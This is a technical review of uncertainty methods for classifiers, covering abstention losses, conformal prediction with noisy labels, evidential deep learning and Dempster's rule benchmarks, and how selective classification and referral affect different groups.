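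The first term is the usual loss on the real classes, which shrinks as a grows. The second is a penalty for abstaining. When a is near zero, abstaining lowers the total loss if −log p is greater than λ, so with λ = 1 the network starts to abstain on cases where p is below 0.37.

In one experiment, 10% of the training pictures had random labels and a smudge. The network learned to abstain on most smudged test pictures and on very few others. In a harder version, every training picture of a monkey had a random label. The network abstained on about 80% of the monkeys in the test set, while an ordinary network often misclassified them with a confidence above 0.9, so a confidence threshold would have let those errors through.

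Abstaining is better than a confident mistake, but it leaves the monkeys unclassified. The network could also abstain on a rare class with correct labels if that class is hard to learn. The experiments don't test this, because their classes were about equally common before the labels changed.

The method can also clean training data. Thulasidasan and colleagues removed the training images that the network still got wrong when it performed best on clean validation data, then trained a new network on the rest. With 40% random label noise on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 85.4% to 90.7%, close to the 91.0% achieved by removing exactly the mislabeled images. With 80% noise on CIFAR-100, the procedure discarded 87% of the data but left a third of the remaining labels wrong, and accuracy rose only from 29.5% to 32.2%.

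Thulasidasan and colleagues show that if the penalty for abstaining is fixed, the network eventually abstains on everything or on nothing. If the penalty is very low, abstaining on every case brings the loss to zero. Otherwise the network keeps learning the labels even while it abstains, and once it has memorised the wrong ones, abstaining no longer lowers the loss. They therefore raise the penalty gradually and use validation data to decide when to stop. The method doesn't guarantee an error rate.

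### Wrong labels in the calibration set

Conformal prediction guarantees that the set contains the label an annotator would give, which may not be the true class. If a share ε of the labels is wrong at random, then

t = (1 − ε) × (rate of including the true class) + ε × (rate of including the wrong label).

Sets usually include the true class more often than a wrong one, so the share of sets that include the true class is usually above t. If t = 0.9, ε = 0.05 and 10% of sets include the wrong label, then 94% include the true class. Random noise therefore tends to make the sets too large and the classifier too cautious.

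Class-wise thresholds can become useless when one class is rare. In the earlier example with a 1% minority and 5% label noise, only 16% of the cases labelled "minority" belonged to that class. To include "minority" for 95% of those cases, the method must include it for at least 94% of the mislabelled majority patients among them. Those patients are a random sample of the majority, so the classifier can predict "majority" for at most about 6% of majority patients and has to abstain on nearly everyone else.

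Noise that depends on the input can have the opposite effect. Suppose annotators label the 30 hardest of 100 minority patients as "majority". The minority threshold is then set using only the 70 easier patients. If the prediction sets include the true class for 95% of those 70 but for none of the other 30, the minority's true coverage is 66.5%. Coverage measured on test labels with the same mistakes would still be 95%.

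De Juan and colleagues note that an estimate of the noise transition matrix can help produce informative conformal sets from noisy labels. But that estimate is least certain for a rare class, so a better use of effort is probably to carefully relabel a few dozen minority calibration cases and a random sample of the cases labelled "majority".

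## Benchmark and field tests of evidential classifiers

In published tests, evidential classifiers usually do slightly better than similar non-evidential ones. In the better-controlled comparisons, the evidential component accounts for only part of that gain. None of them shows that the ignorance mass predicts errors better than ordinary confidence does, and few measure calibration for rare classes.

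### The same fuzzy rules, combined in three ways

Shiraishi and colleagues' test of fuzzy rules is unusually well controlled because only the way of combining the rules changes. In each run, a genetic algorithm learned one set of rules, and the classifier then used them to choose a class by Dempster's rule, by voting, or by following a single rule. In voting, each rule's degree of match is multiplied by a quality score, and the product is added to the total for its class. The single-rule method follows the rule with the highest product. The test also included UCS, which learned its own rules with sharp boundaries instead of fuzzy ones.

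The benchmark used 30 datasets, each split at random 30 times into 90% training and 10% test cases. The table gives each method's average rank by macro F1, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

| Method | After 10 passes through the training data | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 1.85 | 1.97 |
| Voting | 2.32 | 2.47 |
| Single rule | 2.63 | 3.07 |
| UCS | 3.20 | 2.50 |

The differences are smaller than the ranks make them look. After 10 passes, Dempster's rule beat voting by an average of 0.8 points of macro F1 over the 30 datasets, and it was significantly better on seven datasets and significantly worse on two. After 50 passes, the average difference was 0.5 points, and the overall advantage over voting was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.07).

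The yeast data are the most imbalanced of the 30 datasets, with 1,484 cases in ten classes and only five cases (0.34%) in the rarest class. After 10 passes, macro F1 was 36.5 with Dempster's rule and 32.0 with voting. This is little evidence that Dempster's rule helps with rare classes, because following a single rule gave 36.6, and after 50 passes all three methods were within 0.6 points of each other. A test set of 148 cases also contains, on average, only half a case from the rarest class, which is too few to tell from these scores whether any method recognises it.

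Shiraishi and colleagues argue that Dempster's rule helps reduce the bias caused by imbalance. On the other three datasets they name as imbalanced, its lead over voting was −0.2, 3.7 and 6.1 points after 10 training passes, and 0.0, 2.7 and 1.1 points after 50. These results are mildly encouraging, but most of the advantage disappears with longer training.

Random forest and XGBoost were more accurate overall. On the yeast data they reached 62.8% and 59.6%, compared with 57.6% for Dempster's rule. The gap was much larger on a dataset of paddy leaves, at 95.4% and 94.9% against 54.6%. Fuzzy rules are meant to compensate for lower accuracy by being readable, but the average model had 1,344 of them, which makes it hard to read as a whole even though each rule is readable.

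### High ignorance with high accuracy

Macro F1 doesn't measure calibration, but Shiraishi and colleagues also report the average ignorance mass on each dataset, which allows a rough check.

On a two-class dataset about smokers, the average ignorance mass on test cases after 50 passes was 99.9%, yet the classifier was right 95% of the time. Ignorance mass is split equally between the two classes, so the average confidence can't have been much above 50%, and the classifier was underconfident by about 45 points. On a mammography dataset, the ignorance mass was 99% and the accuracy 80%, which implies underconfidence of at least 29 points.

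The ignorance mass also did not reflect how much the classifier had learned. Between 10 and 50 passes, accuracy on the smoker data rose from 76% to 95%, while ignorance stayed above 99%. Shiraishi and colleagues conclude that the ignorance mass quantifies uncertainty adequately, partly because it tends to be higher on test cases than on training cases. After 50 passes, that difference was significant on seven of the 30 datasets. This shows that the mass is higher for unfamiliar cases on some datasets, but not that its size is right.

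### A fuzzy tree that outputs sets of classes

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested their fuzzy decision tree on 30 datasets they selected themselves, measuring accuracy and the area under the risk-coverage curve. A classifier that declined cases at random would have an area equal to its error rate. The further the area falls below the error rate, the better the classifier's confidence separates its errors from its correct predictions.

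| Method | Error rate | Area under the risk-coverage curve |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Gradient boosting | 14.4% | 6.6% |
| EDL network | 15.3% | 7.3% |
| Fuzzy tree with Dempster's rule | 16.8% | 9.2% |
| Logistic regression | 18.9% | 10.6% |
| Fuzzy rules of Shiraishi and colleagues | 21.4% | 17.1% |
| Ordinary decision tree (CART) | 20.2% | 19.9% |

The ordinary decision tree's confidence was almost useless for ranking errors. The fuzzy tree's was much better, with an area slightly over half its error rate, but logistic regression had about the same ratio of area to error rate. The EDL network's ratio was no better than that of random forest, which has no evidential output. The fuzzy tree is therefore a good choice for someone who wants a single readable tree, but it isn't more reliable than the standard alternatives.

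The tree's sets of classes contained the true class 92% of the time. Two older kinds of classifier that also output sets, based on ranges of probabilities, reached only 81% and 82%. Conformal prediction, applied to a small neural network, reached 95% but with larger sets.

The comparison with conformal prediction is slightly unfair to both methods. The conformal sets came from a different model and exceeded their 90% coverage target, so a less cautious version would have had smaller sets. The fuzzy tree's 92% is not guaranteed, and because it is an average over all cases, the figure for a rare class could be low.

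Another test removed one class from the training data and measured how well the tree could detect it as new. The tree's AUC was 0.777, about the same as for the distance to the nearest training cases (0.774). The ignorance mass was uninformative because cases from the new class still matched the existing rules. The tree detected them with a score for how unusual a case's remaining features were for the leaf it reached. This score is a conventional distance measure added to the tree, so the result doesn't count as a success for Dempster-Shafer theory.

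### Evidence when one class is rare

Imbalance also biases a neural network's evidence. Under the losses covered by the earlier proof, an EDL network divides a fixed amount of evidence among the labels in proportion to how often each occurs in similar cases. If 5% of those cases are in the minority class and the total is 8 units, the majority class gets 7.6 units and the minority class gets 0.4. The network then predicts "majority" for the minority cases too, with the same vacuity of 0.2 as for any other case.

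Tong Xia and colleagues adapted evidential deep learning (EDL) to health data with imbalanced classes. Their Hybrid-EDL (2022) oversamples the rare classes and recalibrates the network after training. Their later class-balanced EDL changes the loss to reduce bias in the evidence between classes, and learns a prior distribution instead of using a flat one. They report that both methods improve on standard EDL when classes are imbalanced.

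Hybrid-EDL should be compared with an ordinary softmax network that gets the same oversampling and recalibration. Suppose the minority is also 5% of the whole training set. Oversampling it to half would change the evidence in the example from 7.6 and 0.4 to 4 and 4. The minority would get ten times as much evidence, even though the network had seen no new minority cases. Recalibration would then have to reverse the shift in the probabilities. Class-balanced EDL is more interesting here because it changes how the network learns evidence.

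A newer approach gives more weight to training cases with higher vacuity. In *Disentangling Hardness from Noise*, Ding, Xue and colleagues (2026) train on satellite and aerial images in which some classes are much rarer than others. Their method, DUAL, multiplies part of the loss on each image by (2 × vacuity)³. That part therefore gets 64 times as much weight for an image with a vacuity of 0.8 as for one with a vacuity of 0.2.

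Giving more weight to images with high vacuity has one advantage over giving more weight to those with a high loss. An ordinary picture of a plane mislabelled "ship" has a high loss, but the network may have plenty of evidence about such pictures. The image's vacuity would then be low, and the wrong label would get little weight. A blurred picture could still get too much weight, so DUAL also softens the labels of ambiguous images. The softening formula is weak, however, because it passes the aleatoric uncertainty, which is never negative, through a sigmoid, so even the clearest image gets at least half of the maximum softening.

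The table gives accuracy on the rare classes. TGN is the method with which DUAL's designers mainly compare it.

| Dataset | Largest class divided by smallest | DUAL | TGN | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOTA | 86 | 89.2% | 81.5% | 89.3% |
| DIOR | 54 | 87.5% | 84.5% | 86.9% |
| FGSC-23 (ships) | 25 | 82.7% | 68.9% | 76.1% |

DUAL's gains are between 3 and 14 points over TGN, but −0.1, 0.6 and 6.6 points over the best competitor for rare classes, so much of the apparent gain comes from the choice of baseline. DUAL had the highest overall accuracy on all three datasets, so it didn't sacrifice accuracy on the common classes. These comparisons measure only accuracy. Because DUAL reweights its training data, there is no reason to assume its probabilities are well calibrated.

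### A large fall in calibration error

The most favourable calibration result comes from emotion recognition. *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (Usama and Jung, 2026) gives each type of input, such as sound or text, its own evidential output and combines the outputs with Dempster's rule. The main test used IEMOCAP, a set of 5,531 utterances by ten actors in four roughly balanced emotion classes. The main result is a fall in ECE from 0.153 to 0.042.

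That figure compares the full method with the simplest network in the study. The intermediate versions show where the improvement came from. "Joined features" means the network places the sound and text features side by side, while attention learns how to weight them.

| Output | Method of combination | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Joined features | 76.4% | 0.153 |
| Softmax | Attention | 80.3% | 0.147 |
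| Evidential | Joined features | 79.2% | 0.089 |
| Evidential | Attention | 82.1% | 0.067 |
| Evidential | Dempster's rule | 84.3% | 0.042 |

The evidential output cut the ECE by 42% with joined features and by 54% with attention, and it also improved accuracy. This is the clearest sign in these tests that evidential training can help calibration, but the softmax networks in the table had no temperature scaling. Usama and Jung report that their full method also had a lower ECE than temperature scaling, and that an ensemble of five networks matched it but needed five times the computation.

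The improvement is smaller against stronger baselines. Monte Carlo dropout, which averages repeated predictions while randomly switching off parts of the network, had an ECE of 0.068, and an earlier method that also combines evidential outputs with Dempster's rule had 0.082. The new method's ECE is 0.026 lower than that of Monte Carlo dropout, about a quarter of the headline difference of 0.111.

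Dempster's rule accounts for only part of the last improvement in the table. Replacing joined features with Dempster's rule raised accuracy from 79.2% to 81.5%, slightly below that of the evidential network with attention. A better schedule for the EDL penalty raised it to 82.8%, and an extra loss term that trains the network on the conflict between sources raised it to 84.3%.

Usama and Jung also compared several rules for combining the same evidence. Dempster's rule gave an ECE of 0.042, proportional conflict redistribution 0.048 and Yager's rule 0.072. However, they trained the network with Dempster's rule and used the others only at prediction time, which puts the others at a disadvantage. Removing the conflict term from training raised the ECE with Dempster's rule to 0.058, a larger increase than switching to proportional conflict redistribution caused.

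### Conflict as a warning of errors

The conflict between sources, which Dempster's rule normally discards, proved useful. Usama and Jung ranked the IEMOCAP utterances by different scores and counted the errors among the most doubtful 20% under each score.

| Score | Share of all errors found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% |
| Entropy of the class probabilities | 58% |
| Conflict, without the conflict term in training | 71% |
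| Conflict, with the conflict term | 80% |
| A separate network trained to predict errors | 81% |

Even without special training, conflict outperformed entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. This makes sense when a speaker's words are cheerful and the voice is angry. Conflict also agreed moderately well with human judgements of whether voice and words matched (rank correlation 0.57 on 300 utterances). This supports reporting conflict alongside the prediction, but not reporting vacuity, which is a different quantity.

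The method also handled a bad input well. When Usama and Jung added strong noise to the sound, its accuracy fell to 71.2%, while that of the network with attention fell to 45.3%. Removing the sound also gave 71.2%, so the method had in effect learned to ignore sound that carried no information. These tests cover noisy inputs but not wrong training labels.

Results on an imbalanced dataset were even better, but they are harder to interpret. KEMDy20 contains 13,440 Korean utterances, of which 71% are neutral and only 161 express surprise. The method found more than 90% of the cases in each of the three rare classes and had an overall ECE of 0.038. For this dataset, Usama and Jung also sampled rare classes more often and used focal loss, which gives less weight to cases that the network already classifies well. They tested the method's parts separately only on the balanced IEMOCAP data, so it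 is unclear how much evidence contributed to the rare-class results.

The overall ECE is also a poor measure of calibration on the three rare classes, which make up 5% of the data. If they made up a similar share of predictions, a gap of 0.5 between confidence and accuracy in each class would add only about 0.026 to the ECE.

### Drone detection with several sensors

Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) reached much less favourable conclusions in a study of drone detection, *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection*. They repaired and retrained existing systems, then added evidential parts to them one at a time. This guards against weak baselines, although one retrained competitor still failed and they set it aside.

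In their classification test, a network used video, sound and radio signals to detect whether a drone was present. The test set had 33 ten-second clips, cut into 1,320 segments, with noise added to the video and sound. The last two columns give the AUC, which here is the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a right one. With two classes, ranking answers by entropy is the same as ranking them by confidence.

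| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUC of entropy | AUC of vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outputs, learned weights | 92.4% | 0.154 | 0.496 | – |
| Evidential outputs, averaged | 97.2% | 0.254 | 0.942 | 0.880 |
| Evidential outputs, Dempster's rule | 97.5% | 0.091 | 0.942 | 0.935 |

Accuracy clearly improved with averaged evidential outputs. Allowing for the small number of independent clips, the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.6 to 11.1 points. Golovchits and colleagues credit the evidential outputs, but the two systems also weighted the sensors differently. The ordinary system learned its sensor weights from clean data, so it could rely too heavily on video that became noisy in the test. The evidential system gave all three sensors equal weight. No version averaged ordinary outputs with equal weights, so part of the gain may come from the simpler averaging.

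Vacuity was no better than entropy at ranking errors, however the evidence was combined. Even the large difference in entropy between the ordinary and evidential systems is uncertain, because the errors were concentrated in four to eight clips.

Dempster's rule was only 0.3 points more accurate than averaging, with an interval from −0.7 to 1.7, but its ECE was much lower. At an accuracy of 97.2%, overconfidence can contribute at most 0.028 to the ECE, so almost all of the 0.254 for averaging must be underconfidence. Dempster's rule raises confidence when sources agree, which here corrected most of the calibration error. Temperature scaling achieved an even lower ECE, reducing the ordinary system's from 0.154 to 0.057.

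The same property was harmful when Golovchits and colleagues added noise to all three sensors. Both evidential systems then classified almost every input as a drone and were about 64% to 66% accurate. The ECE was 0.148 with averaging and 0.328 with Dempster's rule, probably because the rule counted the sensors' shared failure as agreement.

### Finding drones among empty background

Locating drones in video is a harder test because nearly all of each frame is background. Golovchits and colleagues cite Durasov and colleagues (2024), who found that this extreme imbalance makes standard EDL underconfident about real objects.

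On 121 sequences of colour and infrared video, vacuity ranked errors with an AUC of 0.972, against 0.959 for the ordinary detection score. But 85% of the detections were errors, and most of those had such low scores that they were easy to catch with any measure. Among detections with a score of at least 0.3, which an operator deciding whether to act would mostly care about, the AUC was 0.818 for vacuity and 0.868 for the detection score. The intervals overlap, so vacuity may not be worse, but there is no sign that it is better.

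The evidential versions also tracked drones less well. A standard tracking score, which penalises missed objects, false alarms and confused identities, fell from 64.3 to 55.9 with averaged evidence and to 56.6 with Dempster's rule. Calibration improved, however, with the ECE falling from 0.051 to about 0.036. In a separate test on thermal video, the evidential detector raised the number of drone-free frames with a false box from 80 to 290, out of 1,735.

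Conflict could not help in the colour and infrared test because the system looked for only one class, and under Dempster's rule sources conflict only when they support different classes. Golovchits and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Suttorp and colleagues in which colour and thermal cameras hardly ever disagreed, and a rule that discounted conflicting evidence did no better than one that didn't. In the emotion data, voice and words did disagree, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

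### Evidence from language models

Language models can also supply the evidence. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to judge the facts of 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, half of them with a violation. Cases had 20 to 25 paragraphs on average. Each model scored every paragraph by how strongly it pointed to a violation, and also gave a probability for the whole case.

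| Probability of a violation | ECE, Claude Opus 4.8 | ECE, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own, for the whole case | 0.158 | 0.205 |
| Average of its paragraph scores | 0.160 | 0.125 |
| Paragraph scores combined by several rules, including Dempster's | 0.457 | 0.463 |

Simple averaging did not harm calibration, but the elaborate combination made it much worse and also ranked the cases less well, with an AUC of 0.816 instead of 0.830 for Claude and 0.783 instead of 0.851 for GPT-5.5. A word-frequency model that used no language model reached 0.831 with the same combination.

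Saka blames the class ratio. The Bayesian step in the combination starts from the 89.8% share of violations in the training data, although the test sample has 50%, and Saka writes that this pulls the probabilities towards "violation". The published formula can have the opposite effect. It divides the odds from each paragraph by the starting odds of 8.8, so any score below 0.898 counts against a violation. Twenty neutral paragraphs, each with a score of 0.5, would reduce the odds of a violation to about 1 in 10¹⁸. A classifier that was certain about every case and right about half of them would have an ECE of 0.5, close to the measured values.

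Correcting the class ratio would not be enough, because the formula treats the paragraphs as independent. Starting from even odds, twenty paragraphs with a score of 0.6 would give a probability of 99.97%. Dempster's rule also assumes independence, and twenty paragraphs with a mass of just 0.2 on "violation" would give a belief of 0.99. Saka found that on long cases Dempster's rule gave confident wrong answers, with an accuracy below chance, and recommends removing it. The rule improved calibration with three drone sensors that measured different things and were underconfident, but overlapping paragraphs from one document are close to the worst case for it.

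Saka then removed Dempster's rule, recalibrated the scores and used separate thresholds for each class to decide which cases needed a lawyer. On the full set of 1,000 cases, the system's unreviewed answers were 96.8% accurate, up from 85.9% before these changes. Unreviewed errors fell from 3.8% of all cases to 0.5%. These figures imply that the improved system answered only about 16% of cases by itself, and that it would have been wrong in about 13.5% of cases if it had answered them all. Always answering "violation" would have been wrong in 10.2% of cases.

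## Experiments on which groups abstention helps or harms

Abstention usually raises the average accuracy of the answers a classifier still gives, but it can lower accuracy for a group whose errors come with high confidence. Groups can also differ in how often the classifier refers their cases to a person, and in whether that person decides better. Error rates, referral rates and the benefit of referral need separate measurements, because groups can be equal on one and very unequal on another.

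### Accuracy by group as coverage falls

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) first set out the problem in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They chose five datasets in which a network can often predict the label from an attribute that tends to accompany it. In Waterbirds, for example, waterbirds usually appear in front of water. Each combination of label and attribute forms a group, and networks do badly on groups where the attribute suggests the wrong label, such as waterbirds on land. Such groups can be very small. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training pictures in Waterbirds, and blond men 0.9% of those in CelebA.

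Jones and colleagues trained standard image and text networks to minimise the average loss, then gradually raised the confidence threshold.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading attribute | Worst group's accuracy as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair in photographs | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung on X-rays | Support device, such as a chest drain | Mixed |
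| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Abstention raised average accuracy on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, answering only the more confident half of the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the second-worst group's from 77% to 95%. The X-ray result is the most worrying in practice. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a drain, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the fluid. It then does worst on patients with fluid but no drain, who may not have a diagnosis yet.

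### Why confident errors reverse the effect

Jones and colleagues explain these results with a quantity they call the margin, which is unrelated to the margin of a support vector machine. It is half the log-odds of the predicted class, with a minus sign if the prediction is wrong. A threshold τ removes every case with a margin between −τ and τ, so

accuracy = P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)].

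If a group's correct answers have margins just above zero and its errors have margins far below zero, raising the threshold removes the correct answers first. The table shows three groups with normally distributed margins (standard deviation 1) at a threshold of τ = 1, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.88.

| Average margin | Accuracy with no abstention | Coverage at the threshold | Accuracy at the threshold |
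|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

Jones and colleagues prove that, for symmetric distributions, accuracy rises with the confidence threshold if it is at least 50% at full coverage, and falls otherwise. The proof requires the logarithm of the cumulative distribution to be concave below the mean, which is true of the normal distribution and many others. The result fits CelebA, where the worst group's accuracy started below 50%. It doesn't cover the worst groups in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, whose distributions were skewed by a long tail of confident errors. Their accuracy started above 50%, rose at first, and then fell.

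Even when abstention helps the worst group, it may help the others more. To measure this, Jones and colleagues built a group-agnostic reference, which keeps the same numbers of right and wrong answers as the classifier but draws them at random from all groups. Suppose the first row of the table describes 90% of cases and the second row describes 10%. At the threshold, the classifier keeps 58% of its right answers and 17% of its wrong ones overall. If it kept those same shares in the smaller group, that group's accuracy would be 84%, but it is actually 68%. On the real datasets, the worst groups' accuracy was also well below the reference.

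A large accuracy gap at full coverage makes the reference hard to match. If the worst group has an error rate of 20% and everyone else has 5%, the worst group needs at least four times as high a density of margins near zero, which means many more barely confident predictions. The real worst groups instead had many confident errors.

### Training for the worst group

Jones and colleagues therefore tried to close the accuracy gap before adding abstention. They used group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. This method requires group labels during training but not afterwards. Training this way made the groups' accuracies and margin distributions more similar, and abstention then improved the worst group's accuracy at a rate close to the reference. Small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

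Wrong test labels probably explain some of the exceptions. On MultiNLI, accuracy in two groups dropped when the network answered only the cases it was most confident about. Jones and colleagues inspected the 20 most confident examples from those groups and found that 17 were mislabelled. At very low coverage, a few mislabelled test cases can look like confident errors by the network.

### A rare class without a misleading shortcut

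A shortcut also fails on the smallest groups in these datasets, so the results can't show whether rarity alone is enough to cause harm. Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2023) tested rarity more directly in *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know*. They sampled one class of CIFAR-10 at 50%, 25%, 10% or 1% of its usual rate and left the other nine unchanged, then did the same with FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. At 1%, the reduced CIFAR-10 class has about 50 training pictures, while every other class has 5,000.

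With ordinary training, the classifier accepted minority pictures late, when coverage was already high. But at every sampling rate, it accepted correctly classified minority pictures before misclassified ones. Abstention would therefore refer minority cases more often than majority cases, but make the remaining minority answers more reliable.

Rabanser and colleagues also trained with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any single training example. Training caps each example's influence on the weights and adds random noise. As they strengthened the privacy protection, accuracy on the minority class fell and the model's confidence on that class's pictures spread over the whole range. At low sampling rates, wrong answers often ranked ahead of correct ones.

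In a simulation with 1,000 majority points and one minority point, ordinary training moved the decision boundary to classify the minority point correctly. Private training limited that point's influence, so the model misclassified it, with more confidence as the privacy protection got stronger.

Imbalance alone does not necessarily make abstention fail. In these experiments it mainly led to unequal referral, and the ranking reversed only when privacy noise also kept the network from learning the rare class. The evidence is limited to one class in each of two image collections. Where classes overlap more, minority errors can still go unnoticed among confident majority predictions, as in the earlier example, where 960 such predictions included 20 minority errors.

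### Unequal referral

The choice of confidence score also affects which groups a classifier abstains on. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) compares two scores, the gap between the two highest logits and the highest logit alone, for networks that match pictures with text descriptions. Switching between them changes which cases the network answers but not its predictions.

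The threshold was set to target 80% coverage. The shortfall is overall coverage minus coverage for the least-answered group. The last two columns give the change in error rate among answered cases after switching from the logit gap to the highest logit. All figures in the table are in percentage points. NICO++ contains 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as different surroundings.

| Network | Waterbirds shortfall, logit gap | Waterbirds shortfall, highest logit | Change in overall error, Waterbirds | Change in worst-group error, NICO++ |
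|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 13.3 | 4.2 | +2.3 | +5.4 |
| LAION CLIP | 22.0 | 4.0 | +1.9 | +6.6 |
| SigLIP | 15.6 | 6.2 | +1.5 | +6.6 |

On Waterbirds, a large logit gap partly reflects agreement between the bird and its background, and swapping the background changed the gap. Using the highest logit instead made coverage much more equal across groups but modestly increased overall error. On NICO++, using the highest logit did more harm than good.

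Sahoo and colleagues also added random noise to the logit gap, which evens out coverage but raises the error rate. This noisy score is a useful baseline because a new score should at least beat it. The highest logit did on Waterbirds, but not on NICO++ with OpenAI CLIP. Their results partly replicate those of Jones and colleagues. With the logit gap, the worst group's error rate was clearly above the group-agnostic reference in five of six Waterbirds tests. In one test, it was 28.1%, against 22.7% for the reference.

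Some groups have harder cases, so unequal abstention rates aren't necessarily unfair. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict how pupils will answer mathematics questions. The abstention rate was 19–22% for every gender group, but it was higher in school years 9 to 11 (22–29%) than in years 5 to 8 (15–18%). Older pupils get harder questions, which probably explains their higher rate.

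Group averages can also be misleading. *Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that one group can have smaller conformal sets than another overall but larger ones within finer categories such as occupation. Referral rates can reverse in the same way. Suppose a classifier refers 10% of women and 8% of men in easy occupations, and 50% of women and 45% of men in hard ones. If 80% of the women but only 20% of the men have easy occupations, the overall referral rate is 18% for women and about 38% for men, even though women have the higher rate in both kinds of occupation.

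### Lower error in exchange for more referral

Reducing a group's errors can require referring more of its members. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used survey answers from 442,067 Americans to identify people who had had a heart attack. They applied conformal prediction with a target set coverage of 90%, but using one threshold for everyone gave only 82% coverage for people aged 60 and over. The classifier referred 58.6% of this older group, compared with 3.5% of people aged 18 to 39, yet 44% of its single-class answers for the older group were wrong.

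Separate thresholds for each group restored set coverage but raised referral in the older group to 71.2%, leaving only 28.8% of that group's sets with a single class. Since 10% of all sets miss the true class, about 35% of these remaining answers would still be wrong if no sets were empty.

Which group is worse off also depends on which errors one counts. The prediction sets included the true label for 86% of men, which was below target. But when Bin Tareaf and colleagues screened with a single risk threshold instead, they detected 89.0% of past heart attacks in men and 75.4% in women. Using separate thresholds for men and women nearly closed that gap, but widened the difference between the sexes in the share of positive predictions that were correct.

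Low set coverage for high-risk patients also occurs outside heart disease. In forecasts of Alzheimer's disease, *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found it in 57 of 68 combinations of patient group, model and target, although average coverage always met the target.

### Setting referral rates in advance

*Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) presents a method that lets the user choose an abstention rate for each group. The method adjusts an existing two-class classifier to meet those rates while giving every group the same share of positive answers. Within those limits, it aims for the lowest error rate among the answered cases. Each group gets its own decision threshold and band of probabilities in which the classifier abstains.

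The adjustment requires unlabelled cases from every group, and it approximately meets both constraints no matter how poor the original classifier is. The guarantee is weaker for small groups. With two groups, the bound guarantees with 95% probability that a group's abstention rate is within about 8 percentage points of its target if the group has 1,000 unlabelled cases, and within 2.4 points if it has 10,000.

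Schreuder and Chzhen tested the method on Adult, a set of about 48,000 US census records, by predicting whether people earned more than $50,000. They grouped people by sex and tested abstention rates from 1% to 20%. The adjusted classifier met both constraints. At moderately low abstention rates, its answers were at least as accurate as the original classifier's, overall and for each sex.

The method requires each new person's group, which an organisation may not record or may not have permission to use. Equal positive rates among the answered cases also don't guarantee equal rates in the final decisions. Suppose 30 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women are high earners, and a perfect classifier has to decline 20 people of each sex. It can equalise the rates by declining 20 high-earning men and 20 low-earning women. The positive rate is then 10 out of 80, or 12.5%, for both sexes. If reviewers then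 decide the declined cases correctly, the final rates are 30% for men and 10% for women.

Fixed abstention rates could still help prevent institutions from deliberately deferring people they would rather not serve, a misuse that *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns about. But Schreuder and Chzhen assume that reviewers handle the declined cases accurately and fairly, and experiments with people call that assumption into question.

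### Unequal benefit from prediction sets

Conformal sets may help people more with some groups than with others. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 600 paid participants, who each answered 50 questions. Some had no help, some saw sets made with one threshold for all groups, and others saw sets made with a separate threshold for each group.

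Separate thresholds made set coverage more equal but set sizes less equal. When participants guessed people's occupations from photographs, the largest difference in set coverage between age groups fell from 11.4 to 2.6 points, while the largest difference in average set size rose from 0.75 to 3.16 occupations. Compared with no help, these sets multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.37 for photographs of younger people and by 0.91 for those of older people. A participant who would be right 60% of the time without help would therefore be right 67% of the time for younger people and 58% for older people. The decrease for older people was not statistically significant, but separate thresholds made the benefit less equal in all three tasks.

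*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with language models instead of the participants. The table shows how much more the odds improved for the most-helped group than for the least-helped group.

| Task and groups | People, one threshold | People, separate thresholds | Language models, one threshold | Language models, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
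| Occupation from photographs, by age | 26% | 51% | 9% | 38% |
| Occupation from biographies, by gender | 12% | 33% | 7% | 8% |
| Emotion from speech, by gender | 1% | 28% | 11% | 79% |

The language models agreed with people on which method was less equal, but not on the size of the difference, so they are more useful for screening methods than for estimating harm. Liu and colleagues then compared five conformal methods on four tasks. More equal set sizes tended to go with more equal benefit, while more equal coverage tended to go with less equal benefit. With only five methods per task, this is suggestive but doesn't prove that equalising set sizes would help. Equalising them could also leave the harder group with sets that miss the true class more often.

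### Human decisions after abstention

In a two-class problem, a prediction set containing both classes doesn't help a reviewer choose between them, so the result depends on how well the reviewer decides alone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 259 clinicians who treated hospital patients described in written cases. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these, or none.

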